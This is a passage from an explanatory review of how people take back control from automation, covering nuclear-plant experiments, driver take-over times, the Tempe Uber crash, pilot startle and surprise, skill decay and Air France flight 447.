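| Systemic failure | The automation acts on bad data, works outside its operating envelope, conflicts with other automation or hides a failed component | The false height on flight 1951 |
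| Interaction breakdown | The design hides or misrepresents what the automation is doing, or is too complex to operate | An autopilot enters a mode the crew did not expect |

A separate group covers slips and misconceptions by people and organisations, such as entering the wrong settings. The categories overlap; flight 1951, for example, also involved an unexpected mode. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, proposed a complementary classification based on Rasmussen's three kinds of behaviour. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, wanted to go further and study how a whole system of people and machines responds.

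Endsley objected that nobody had shown that people respond differently to the categories. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that this evidence was missing and said that experiments at Halden were under way to collect it. There is a practical reason to expect a difference. If automation suddenly stops, a higher degree of automation leaves the person more work to resume. If automation hides a fault, more capable automation may hide it for longer, as a more accurate autopilot does. The failure in the nuclear experiment was milder than either of these. The stuck valve prevented the conditions for the next step of the procedure from being met, so the automation could not proceed. Halting at the faulty step may even help the crew to find the fault.

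Driving experiments are no more varied. In a review for the same debate, Kanaan and Donmez found that most of them used an unexpected mode change or a similar take-over scenario, and only two used a systemic failure.

### Newer experiments

Other nuclear studies have not settled the matter. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures and found that more automation improved performance and reduced workload but lowered situation awareness. The loss of awareness is consistent with the lumberjack effect and contradicts Jamieson and Skraaning's result, but the study does not show how well operators recover if the procedures themselves fail. Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant*, studied how automating a procedure affects workload and trust. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance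 in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, published in *Human Factors*, starts from the 2014 meta-analysis and treats impaired awareness as the likely cause of slow or inaccurate take-overs.

The new Halden experiments directly study systemic failures. Operators work individually in a simulator of a small modular reactor, in scenarios where automation may hide a fault or two automatic systems may work against each other. A programme from Skraaning's institute (IFE, 2024) lists a presentation of the second experiment for May 2025. Skraaning says the aim is to find out how such failures affect people and what would help them. To test the lumberjack effect, the researchers would also have to vary the degree of automation while keeping the failure the same.

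### An experiment that could settle the dispute

The two sides have mostly studied different things, so their results don't refute each other. Onnasch and colleagues provide moderate evidence that, in fairly simple tasks, people recover less well from a complete breakdown of the automation after using more of it. Jamieson and Skraaning found no clear effect of this kind when professional crews dealt with a broken component while their automation was still running.

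A decisive experiment would use licensed crews and two versions of one system. The first version would analyse the situation and leave the crew to choose and carry out each action. The second would do all three. After a long period of reliable operation, each crew would meet one unexpected failure. For half the crews using each version, the automation would stop working; for the other half, it would keep running but mask a fault in the plant. The researchers would measure each crew's performance on the same task before and after the failure, and would ask the crew about the plant's current state shortly before the failure. Wickens's account predicts that crews with the second version will do better before the failure and worse after it, and that their lower awareness will explain at least part of the difference.

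The main obstacle is the number of crews needed. Since a crew can be surprised only once, the comparison has to be between different crews. Detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations with 80 per cent power takes about 26 crews per group, or 104 for all four groups. Detecting half a standard deviation takes about 64 per group, or 256 in total. No single nuclear simulator is likely to host that many crews in a reasonable time, but airlines regularly train their pilots in simulators, and several airlines could run the same scenario.

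The researchers would also have to decide beforehand how small a difference would count as no practical effect. Otherwise, a non-significant result would restart the argument about statistical power. Loft recommends Bayesian statistics, which can measure how strongly the data favour "no effect" over a specified alternative. Jamieson and Skraaning worry that the answer would depend on subjective starting assumptions. If both sides agreed on those assumptions before testing any crews in the simulator, either side would find it harder to dismiss the result.

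## How much time does a driver need to take over?

Most measurements of how quickly people resume control from automation come from driving. An experimenter can put dozens of ordinary drivers through the same event in a simulator, whereas licensed nuclear crews are scarce. The measurements concern two of the levels of driving automation defined by the engineering body SAE International. In supervised driving (level 2), the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and step in whenever the car cannot handle a situation, with or without a warning. In conditional automation (level 3), the car also monitors the road, so the driver may do something else but must take over when the car requests it.

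### The stages of a take-over

Suppose the driver on the way to the airport has a level 3 car and is reading email on a phone. The car is travelling at 110 kilometres an hour when it chimes because roadworks have closed the lane ahead.

| Stage | What the driver does | What researchers can record |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the request | Hears the chime | First movement of the eyes away from the phone |
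| Looking up | Looks at the road | Eyes on the road |
| Hands and feet to the controls | Drops the phone, grips the wheel, finds the pedal | First touch of the wheel or pedal |
| Understanding the scene | Sees that the lane closes and that a van is alongside | Nothing directly; researchers have to test it |
| Deciding | Chooses to brake and move in behind the van | First deliberate steering or braking |
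| Stabilising the car | Settles into the new lane at a safe speed | Lane position, acceleration, distance to other vehicles |

The stages overlap, and a driver can grip the wheel well before understanding the scene. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, define take-over time as the interval from the request to the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually detect that input when the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10 per cent. Take-over time therefore excludes the last stage, but the time budget has to cover it. At 110 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 31 metres every second.

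### What makes drivers faster or slower

The usual baseline is *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which collected 520 average take-over times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The slowest drivers were responding to a request that counted down from 60 seconds, so they had no reason to hurry. Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and found no agreement on a single take-over time for every situation.

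NRSO, the road safety observatory at the National Technical University of Athens, describes another meta-analysis, in which Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis combined 51 studies of levels 2 and 3. The resulting equation for mean take-over time appears in the summary of a dissertation by Sekadakis, *Safety Assessment and Behaviour Modelling of Take-Over Dynamics in Automated Driving*. Its main terms agree with the earlier analysis on some points and contradict it on others:

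| Condition | Zhang and colleagues | Sekadakis and Yannis |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s (larger budget against smaller) | +0.11 s per extra second |
| Alert or request, against none | −0.58 s | −4.08 s |
| Level 3, against level 2 | +0.53 s (model) | +0.31 s |
| More traffic | +0.49 s | −0.68 s per step in volume |
| Urgent situation | −1.28 s (model) | +2.32 s |
| Older drivers | No consistent effect | +0.03 s per year of age |
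| Device held in the hand | +1.33 s | Not in the equation |
| Second take-over, against the first | −1.00 s | Not in the equation |

The entries marked "model" are estimates from a regression across all 129 studies. The others in that column are averages from experiments that compared two conditions directly, so they are better evidence about causes.

The contradiction over urgency may come from how the two analyses define it. Zhang and colleagues based their urgency ratings partly on the time budget, so "urgent" often meant that the driver had under eight seconds. Sekadakis and Yannis have a separate term for the time budget, so their urgency term covers whatever else makes a scenario urgent, possibly including a harder decision. The disagreement about traffic is harder to explain. Drivers surrounded by other cars have more to check before they act, but heavy traffic may also keep them more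 alert. The four-second benefit from an alert is larger than the average take-over time in the earlier analysis, so the alert term probably also reflects other differences between the studies.

Zhang and colleagues found with all three of their methods that holding a device delays take-over, which makes this effect easier to trust. Much of the delay is physical, because moving the arms from a phone or tablet to the wheel takes longer than perceiving the request and working out what it means. Looking at a fixed screen added only about 0.3 seconds. Drivers whose eyes had been closed took 1.19 seconds longer than alert drivers with no other task, though this result rests on five or fewer studies.

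The situation on the road can also matter more than the driver's previous task. In *When Context Dominates*, a simulator experiment by Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), drivers encountered either a pedestrian or a crashed vehicle while doing nothing else, talking or performing a memory task. Their manoeuvres were longer and more variable with the pedestrian, while the tasks had smaller effects on their control of the car. None of the tasks involved holding anything, so the result does not conflict with the finding about phones.

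### Why more time makes drivers slower and better

Drivers with more time use some of it. The 2025 preprint of *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* lists experiments that tried several time budgets, including studies led by Gold (2013), Shahini (2023) and Wu (2024). Subtracting the mean take-over time from the budget gives the time left for the manoeuvre:

| Experiment | Time budget | Mean take-over time | Time left |
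|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 5 s | 2.10 s | 2.90 s |
| Gold | 7 s | 2.89 s | 4.11 s |
| Shahini | 5 s | 2.05 s | 2.95 s |
| Shahini | 8 s | 2.45 s | 5.55 s |
| Shahini | 10 s | 2.60 s | 7.40 s |
| Wu | 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s |
| Wu | 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s |
| Wu | 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s |
| Wu | 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s |

In Shahini's experiment, drivers with five extra seconds started to act only about half a second later. Sekadakis and Yannis's equation has the same rate of increase. So drivers with a longer time budget start later but still have far more time to steer and brake. A longer budget doesn't always delay drivers, though. In an experiment by Clark and Feng (2017), they were slightly faster with 7.5 seconds than with 4.5.

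According to Zhang and colleagues, drivers with more time take longer because they have less reason to respond as fast as they can. A driver with two seconds acts at once, but the same driver with ten seconds can first check the mirrors and sit up properly. Several studies the researchers reviewed found that drivers with little time responded fast but dangerously, by braking or steering too hard. Sekadakis and Yannis likewise found that shorter take-over times went with harder acceleration and braking, more weaving within the lane and moderately more crashes. A short time budget would produce both the quick response and the rough manoeuvre, so this correlation does not mean that acting quickly causes crashes.

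In a simulator experiment in Sekadakis's dissertation, drivers recognised the take-over request sooner with an interface that combined sights, sounds and vibration than with a basic one, but took longer over the take-over itself. Judging the interfaces by take-over time alone would therefore favour the basic one, even though drivers using it came dangerously close to other vehicles more often.

Among drivers in the same experiment, though, those who took over more slowly did not always do so more smoothly. Sekadakis sorted them into three groups. The quickest made fairly smooth adjustments, the slowest accelerated gently, and those in between braked abruptly and varied their speed most. Giving drivers more time probably improves the take-over, but drivers who take over quickly are not necessarily rushed.

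Liang and colleagues argue that take-over quality rises with the time budget and then falls, forming an upside-down U. Drivers who receive a request very early may see nothing wrong and dismiss it as a false alarm. In the 2025 preprint, they called this relationship a hypothesis that still needed validation. The initial improvement has good support, but the evidence they cite for the decline mostly shows that extra time stops helping, not that it does harm. They conclude that the car should adapt the time budget to the driver and the situation.

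### Why the average is a poor target

The average take-over time is 2.72 seconds, so a car that allowed only that long would give a large share of its drivers too little time. Take-over times are right-skewed, meaning most drivers respond fairly quickly and a minority take much longer. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has this shape.

As an illustration, take a lognormal distribution with a median of 2.5 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.5. The share of drivers who take longer than t seconds is

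P(T > t) = 1 − Φ((ln t − ln 2.5) / 0.5)

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. This gives:

| Time | Drivers who need longer |
|---|---|
| 2.8 s (the mean) | 40% |
| 4 s | 17% |
| 7 s | 2% |
| 10 s | 0.3% |

The spread in the illustration is realistic, because its standard deviation is about half the mean, as in an experiment that Liang and colleagues cite. In that experiment, young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds.

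Experiments commonly give drivers seven seconds to take over, and one driver in fifty has not started to act by then. But drivers also need time to complete the manoeuvre. If avoiding the roadworks takes three seconds of steering and braking, the driver has to begin within four, and 17 per cent do not. To reduce that share to 1 per cent, the car would have to allow about eleven seconds, eight for the take-over and three for the manoeuvre.

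Even this calculation is optimistic about the slowest drivers, because a driver who never responds has no take-over time and experimenters leave that driver out of the average. A sleeping driver may not wake for any chime, and no reasonable time budget solves that problem unless the car can also bring itself to a safe stop. Zhang and colleagues point out that crash risk depends on such extreme cases, and they decline to recommend a safe time budget from their averages.

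### Touching the wheel and understanding the traffic

Drivers can put their hands on the wheel almost by reflex. According to Liang and colleagues, two studies found that the time this takes hardly changes with the situation. Understanding the traffic takes longer, and Lu (2020) measured how much longer in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*.

In the first of two experiments, thirty-four people watched clips of traffic from the driver's position, each lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. After each clip, they placed cars on a plan of the road to show where the other vehicles had been and whether they were faster or slower than their own car. Their knowledge of how many cars were around them improved with viewing time and levelled off between 7 and 12 seconds. The average driver in Zhang and colleagues' data started to steer or brake sooner than that, in less than 3 seconds.

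In the second experiment, thirty-two people watched similar clips, some of which showed a car ahead slowing to a standstill in their lane. They had to choose between doing nothing, swerving left, swerving right and only braking. They chose correctly 75 per cent of the time when the clip showed the hazard and lasted 9 seconds. The hazard did not generally affect how well they could reconstruct the traffic, except in the one-second clips, where the car ahead kept them from looking in the rear-view mirror. A driver in that position might swerve into a lane without knowing what is in it.

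These results don't directly show how long a driver needs to take over. The participants were already looking at the screen, so a driver who is reading would need extra time to look up. On the other hand, a driver can brake safely without knowing the position of every nearby car, and someone watching clips has less at stake than someone about to crash. The experiments do show that a quick first input is poor evidence of awareness. A driver who brakes after two seconds may be responding sensibly while still working out the rest of the situation.

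### When the car makes no request

Take-over time is normally measured from a request to take over. In supervised driving there may be no request, because the car may not detect the problem. The system may have stopped working as intended without warning (a silent failure), or it may have a known limitation, such as being unable to recognise certain objects. The driver then has to notice the danger and realise that the car will not respond to it.

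Researchers from Volvo Cars and Chalmers University of Technology studied a known limitation of automated driving on a test track near Gothenburg. Drivers supervised a car that appeared to drive itself, but a hidden driver controlled it from the back seat. For thirty minutes it followed another car without trouble. Then the car in front swerved out of the lane and revealed either an inflatable car or a bag of rubbish about 60 metres, or three seconds, ahead. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning.

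In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) reported that 21 of 76 drivers hit the object while looking at it. The experimenters had told all of them about the system's limits, explained that they were responsible for supervising it, and reminded them to watch the road when their attention strayed.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, went through the video second by second. The object came into view about eleven seconds before impact, but the car in front then hid it again. Of the drivers who crashed, none braked, about a third never put their hands on the wheel, and about half never steered, so at least a few held the wheel without turning it. Every driver who avoided the object had started steering at least a second before reaching it.

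Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no clear difference. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who did not have to, and the two groups started steering at about the same time. The groups are too small to rule out a modest benefit. Pipkorn and colleagues note that holding the wheel might help in other situations, such as when the car suddenly steers the wrong way, and might stop drivers from picking up a phone.

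Trust in the automation seems to matter more. All 21 drivers who crashed said that they had trusted the car to handle the situation, and most had expected it to act. But they rated their trust after the crash, when they had a reason to say that they had trusted the car. The ratings are more convincing because, across the whole group, drivers with high trust typically began to steer later, 1.1 seconds before reaching the object compared with 1.9 seconds for those with low trust. In terms of situation awareness, the drivers who crashed perceived the object but wrongly anticipated what their own car would do.

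In a second test-track experiment, described in *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020), the car did request a take-over, five or six seconds before a vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed roadworks. Every driver resumed control and none hit the cones. They performed about as well as they did after driving manually.

The request may not explain all of the difference, because the experiments also differed in the obstacle and in what drivers were supposed to be doing beforehand. Its timing probably helped a great deal, though. In many simulator studies, the request and the hazard appear together, so drivers have to free their hands while the danger approaches, whereas a manual driver can act at once. Pipkorn points out that some of the apparent harm from automation may therefore be the time needed to get ready, rather than a loss of awareness or skill. Asking drivers to take over before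 the hazard appears removes that disadvantage, but the car can do this only if it can predict the hazard.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system. An operator sat at the wheel to supervise it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence:

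| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 19 minutes | The system starts driving the vehicle |
| 5.6 s | The system detects the pedestrian |
| About 1 s | The operator, who has been looking down towards her phone, looks up |
| 0.02 s | The operator starts to steer left |
| 0 s | The vehicle hits the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour |

The system tracked the woman until the crash but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, the situation required more braking than its designers allowed. They had not let the system use emergency braking to make a crash less severe, and relied on the operator to act instead. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

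The operator started steering about a second after she looked up, which is fast by the standards of the experiments. The problem was that the system had been tracking something in the road for more than four and a half seconds while she, the only person who could prevent the crash, was looking elsewhere. The vehicle approached at 45 miles an hour, a speed at which it would cover about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

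The Board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber for assessing the risks inadequately, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little about their complacency, and listed the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as further factors. Its finding about attention is persuasive, but the test-track experiments suggest that an operator who was watching the road and saw the pedestrian could still have waited for the vehicle to brake.

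### How far the numbers apply to real roads

Almost all figures for take-over time come from simulators; only 5 of the 129 studies in Zhang and colleagues' analysis used a real car. People in a simulator know they cannot be hurt, which may give them less reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues therefore trust the direction of an effect, such as the delay from a handheld phone, more than its size in seconds.

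The meta-analysis of 129 studies found no significant difference in take-over time between simple and sophisticated simulators. This is mildly reassuring, but the most realistic category consisted mainly of simulators on moving platforms, so the result is weak evidence about real cars. Repetition is also a problem, because in 92 of the studies the same people took part in more than one condition, and drivers take over about a second faster the second time. On the road, a driver may go months without a take-over request, so the slower first response is more relevant.

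Supervised driving also delays responses in simulators. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later and closer to a collision in Level 2 driving than in manual driving. The test track is more realistic than a simulator, but the only other traffic was the car in front, and the participants were Volvo employees, though none worked on automated driving.

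For real cars, Liang and colleagues use a 2019 analysis by Favarò and colleagues of 1,143 take-overs reported by four manufacturers. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and Liang and colleagues calculate an overall mean of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the experiments. These drivers were probably mostly trained testers who were watching for the car to fail. Their times show how quickly a prepared person can act, and it would be risky to assume that someone who has been reading email for half an hour could act as quickly.

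## What do stress and lack of practice do to the person who takes over?

When automation disengages at the edge of its operating envelope on a real road or in flight, the person taking over may face a loud alarm and a vehicle that is already behaving abnormally, with no explanation. They may also need skills they last used months ago.

### Startle and surprise

Startle and surprise are different reactions, although people in aviation often use the words interchangeably. Startle is a bodily response to something sudden and intense, such as a bang. Within about a tenth of a second, people reflexively start to blink, raise their shoulders and bend their elbows. If the threat persists, their heart rate and breathing speed up. People are surprised when what happens differs from what they expected, even if nothing startles them. For example, a loud take-over chime may startle a driver without surprising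 them if they have already seen the signs for roadworks. A driver who looks up to find that the car has quietly followed the exit lane is surprised.

A surprised person has to work out what kind of situation they are in before choosing an action. This takes effort and is harder under stress. According to *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method*, attention tends to narrow then. People look for signs that confirm their mistaken understanding instead of seeking new information.

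In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) measured how surprise affected twenty airline pilots in a moving simulator. The pilots first practised recovering from stalls, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. Each pilot then faced the same stall twice, once with warning and once without, in an order that varied between pilots. For the expected stall, the experimenters told pilots that it would happen as the aircraft crossed a landmark. For the surprise stall, pilots believed that they had moved on to a study of false sensations of movement, and the experimenters asked them to rate their motion sickness on a scale displayed beside the throttles as the stall began.

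| Step in the recovery | Pilots who did it, expected stall | Pilots who did it, unexpected stall |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Start by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Push down promptly, and for long enough to avoid further stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the trim to help keep the nose down | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Fourteen pilots completed fewer steps when the stall was unexpected, and none completed more. They rated their surprise at 8.4 out of 10 for the unexpected stall and 1.4 for the expected one. Their anxiety did not differ significantly between the two, so fear probably doesn't explain the result.

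All twenty pilots recovered the aircraft, and on average they lost only about 190 feet more height in the unexpected stall than in the expected one. They took about twice as long to respond, 4.1 seconds instead of 2.0, but they had been looking away from the instruments. This distraction could also explain some of the missed steps, because a pilot who looks up when the aircraft is already stalling has less time to do things in order. The experiment therefore measured the combined effect of surprise and distraction.

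In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) tried to separate startle from surprise. Twenty-six professional pilots flew eight short scenarios in a simulated light aircraft, including an engine failure, a lightning strike and a display that went black. During each scenario they heard a number every 2.5 seconds and had to click a button once if it was odd and twice if it was even. Afterwards they rated their startle and surprise on five-point scales.

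Pilots answered about 0.05 seconds later for each extra point of startle, after adjusting for differences between pilots and between scenarios. Surprise had no significant effect of its own. The work of flying had a much larger effect. An engine failure delayed answers by about a quarter of a second compared with a normal take-off, even after adjusting for startle and surprise. The lightning strike startled pilots most, but its effect on their answers passed quickly.

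These results fit together if startle and surprise do different kinds of harm. Startle seems to slow people down briefly, and surprise makes them more likely to do the wrong thing or do things in the wrong order. Clicking a button requires no understanding of the aircraft, whereas a pilot has to recognise a stall to recover from it.

### How control becomes disorderly

Time pressure makes it harder to recover from surprise, because working out what is happening takes time. When a crew feels that time is running out, it can shift from Hollnagel's tactical mode, in which it follows a plan, towards the scrambled mode, in which its actions are almost random. As it does, it drops goals, so a crew that was flying the aircraft, managing the engines and choosing a runway may end up doing only one of these.

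Woltjer and colleagues observed this in two-person airline crews in a research simulator. In the first of their two experiments, each of twelve crews was approaching an airport in a Boeing 747 after a long flight. A change in the wind and a loss of visibility forced them to abandon the landing. The autopilot then stopped following the heading they had selected. Finally, birds hit the aircraft, stopping one engine and making two others surge until the crew reduced thrust on those two.

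In the second experiment, ten crews took off from Amsterdam in an Airbus A330. About nine minutes later, the oil in one engine began to overheat. A lightning strike then caused a thrust lever fault and made the automatic thrust unreliable in a way the aircraft's manuals did not cover. A storm was moving towards Amsterdam, and the weather was better at other airports.

The researchers classified what the crews and the automation did by level of control. Three of them first used recordings of two crews to agree on what belonged at each level. For the Boeing crews they also judged the control mode, from how much time a crew seemed to think it had, how thoroughly it evaluated results and what it based its decisions on. Three industry experts separately recorded whether each crew had taken a list of desirable actions. The results for nine Boeing crews were:

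| Crew | Control mode, managing the engines | Experts' score | Control mode, second approach | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Tactical to strategic | 71% | Tactical to strategic | 75% |
| 10 | Mostly strategic | 57% | Strategic, then tactical | 75% |
| 1 | Tactical | 57% | Tactical | 63% |
| 8 | Opportunistic | 57% | Mostly tactical | 50% |
| 11 | Opportunistic | 29% | Tactical, then strategic | 75% |
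| 2 | Mostly opportunistic | 29% | Mostly opportunistic | 63% |
| 5 | Scrambled to opportunistic | 29% | Mostly tactical | 38% |
| 4 | Opportunistic, then scrambled | 43% | Mostly opportunistic | 0% |
| 12 | Opportunistic, then scrambled | 14% | Mostly scrambled | 13% |

Crews with more orderly control generally scored higher. They moved often between levels, so that a decision about the plan led to an action, and the result led them back to the plan. Crew 6, for instance, evaluated the engines, acted, evaluated them again, acted again and then reviewed what it had done.

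The better crews also gave themselves more time. Crew 12, by contrast, acted at once after the bird strike and then turned early towards the runway, which left too little time for everything else. Crew 5 discussed the engines at length without deciding anything. Crew 11 managed its engines poorly, but it gave itself more time and planned further ahead on the approach, where it had one of the highest scores. These two tasks largely overlapped, so a crew can evidently have orderly control of one task and disorderly control of another at the same time.

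The Airbus crews differed mainly in how they planned. In the five minutes after they decided to cancel the flight, immediate actions made up 48 per cent of the activities of crews that later landed at Amsterdam, compared with 24 per cent for those that landed at Brussels. Some of the Amsterdam crews were absorbed in the engines, the descent and the nearby weather until they were close to the airport, where the storm surprised them again. Others chose Amsterdam quickly after asking only about the weather there. The highest-scoring crews gathered information about other airports early and reached a decision sooner.

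The link between planning and expert scores is weaker than it looks, because one of the six desirable actions was to avoid landing at Amsterdam. Without that item, the four crews that went straight to Brussels scored between 3 and 5 out of 5, and the other five crews scored 2 or 3. The crews that went straight to Brussels still tended to score higher, but there were only nine crews in total.

The Boeing table has a similar weakness because the researchers picked its nine crews for their especially high or low scores, which tends to exaggerate a relationship. It is also hard to tell whether orderly control improved performance or the more skilled crews were better at both. Every crew used automation, so without a group that flew manually throughout, the study cannot show that automation made anyone's control less orderly.

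### Which skills fade?

Bainbridge thought that operators of automated plants would lose both manual and cognitive skills. She argued that manual skill deteriorates without use, especially in its "gain and timing". An experienced operator moves a process to a new level quickly and smoothly, with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. After years of monitoring, an experienced operator may control the process like a beginner.

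Gain is the size of a correction relative to the error, and a simple model shows why it matters. Suppose a pilot sees that the wings are 10 degrees from level, makes a correction k times the size of the error, waits for the result and then corrects again. After n corrections, the remaining error is

eₙ = 10(1 − k)ⁿ degrees

| Gain (k) | After 1 correction | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.0° | 1.6° | 0.6° |
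| 1.0 | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 1.8 | −8.0° | 6.4° | −5.1° |
| 2.2 | −12.0° | 14.4° | −17.3° |

A practised pilot has a gain close to 1, meaning that each correction roughly matches the error. With a gain of 1.8 the aircraft rocks from side to side before it settles, and with 2.2 each correction makes the error worse. Bainbridge pointed out that out-of-practice operators also find it hard to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the process or from their own corrections. Countering the swings adds to their workload.

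She argued that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and develop it only by using it and seeing the results. Operators who learn about a process in a classroom, without practical exercises, will probably not understand or remember much of it. She worried that the automated plants of her time relied on operators who had learned to control them manually, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

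In a 2014 study, Casner and colleagues tested how well sixteen airline pilots had kept the physical and mental skills of manual flying. The pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more frequent and more serious problems with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising a failed instrument.

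On this evidence, cognitive skills fade most. But the study tested each pilot only once, so it could not measure how much skill anyone had lost. Some may never have been good at navigating without a map. The pilots may also have learned to fly by hand on older aircraft, in which case they belong to the generation Bainbridge expected to cope.

Manual skill can also decline without practice. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. The two studies are compatible if hand-flying becomes less precise without practice but remains adequate for most purposes.

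Practice can also teach a skill too narrowly. In 2013 Casner and two colleagues tested eighteen airline pilots on three emergencies that the pilots regularly rehearsed in training. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike when an emergency came in the usual way, but their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly when it came unexpectedly. They knew the responses, but their training had given them little practice in recognising when to use them. Landman and colleagues note that Casner's team did not report checking whether the unexpected emergencies surprised the pilots, so they included ratings of surprise in their own study.

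### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's air accident investigation authority, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from the aircraft's recorders. This account follows the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

Two copilots were at the controls at 35,000 feet while the captain rested. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to alternate law, a mode in which the computers no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft.

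| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| About 10 seconds | The copilot who is flying has raised the nose to about 11 degrees |
| 18 seconds | The aircraft is climbing at about 6,000 feet a minute |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts to sound |
| About 1 minute 30 seconds | The copilot who is flying says that he has no control of the aircraft, and the captain returns |
| About 2 minutes | The aircraft is falling through 31,500 feet, with its wings meeting the air at about 40 degrees |
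| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

The recordings show that the copilot who was flying kept the aircraft climbing until it ran out of speed. The other copilot noticed the climb and told him to descend, but soon went back to trying to identify the fault. The crew did not carry out the procedure for unreliable airspeed. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that no one mentioned the stall warning, although it sounded continuously for 54 seconds.

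The recordings do not show why they acted this way, and the BEA worded most of its explanations as possibilities. It attributed the excessive first inputs to "the startle effect and the emotional shock" of the disconnection, in a passage the Flight Safety Foundation quoted. The crew may have missed the stall warning because a different alarm sounded for 34 of the next 46 seconds. The pilot flying may also have thought the aircraft was going too fast. He set the thrust to maximum and later reduced it to idle. The BEA described these as conflicting responses, suited partly to a stall and partly to flying too fast.

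Hollnagel would probably call that scrambled control, though the BEA did not use his modes. It described a loss of "cognitive control of the situation" that led to the loss of physical control. At first the copilots divided the work sensibly, with one flying and the other investigating the fault. Then each concentrated on his own task and told the other little about what he intended. By the time the captain came in, he had missed the events that would have helped him understand the fall.

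Lack of practice contributed too, but only partly through the loss of skill that Bainbridge described, because the pilots had never acquired one of the skills they needed. Both copilots had encountered stalls in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions for another Airbus model, but those exercises took place at about 10,000 feet, and the pilots expected the warning. They had no training in flying by hand at cruising altitude, where an aircraft is much closer to a stall.

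Bainbridge's point about classroom knowledge fits better. Air France's manual had 38 pages on the physics of high-altitude flight, and pilots learned the theory for their licences. The BEA nevertheless thought this crew had not absorbed the theory well enough to foresee how quickly a steep climb would slow the aircraft.

The pilot's handling of the roll resembles the model of excessive gain. He tried to keep the wings level, but his corrections were so large that they kept the aircraft rocking. In alternate law the aircraft responded to sideways stick movements differently from normal, so even well-practised habits might have misled him.

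The BEA concluded that another crew could fail to react in the same way. In earlier incidents with faulty airspeed readings, pilots had also tended to dismiss the stall warning as false. The BEA also criticised the design of the aircraft, which showed no message that the computers had rejected the airspeed readings. The display that guides a pilot's steering disappeared and reappeared several times, and it sometimes indicated that the pilot should raise the nose.

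Later accounts build on the report but add little evidence about what the pilots were thinking. Inside Science describes how Landman's group explains accidents like this one by distinguishing startle from surprise. A sudden disconnection can cause both. The explanation is plausible, but nobody can measure how surprised these pilots were, because they died in the accident.

The French courts were deciding who was legally responsible. A lower court acquitted Airbus and Air France in 2023, finding that they had made some errors but that there was no certain causal link with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On 21 May 2026 an appeals court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and held them solely responsible. Airways reports that the court thought the crash could have been prevented if known risks, including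 icing of the probes and inadequate pilot training, had been addressed sooner. The BEA's report listed the crew's actions among the events that led to the accident, but it was not meant to assign blame. The legal battle was expected to continue, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026).

### Can training help?

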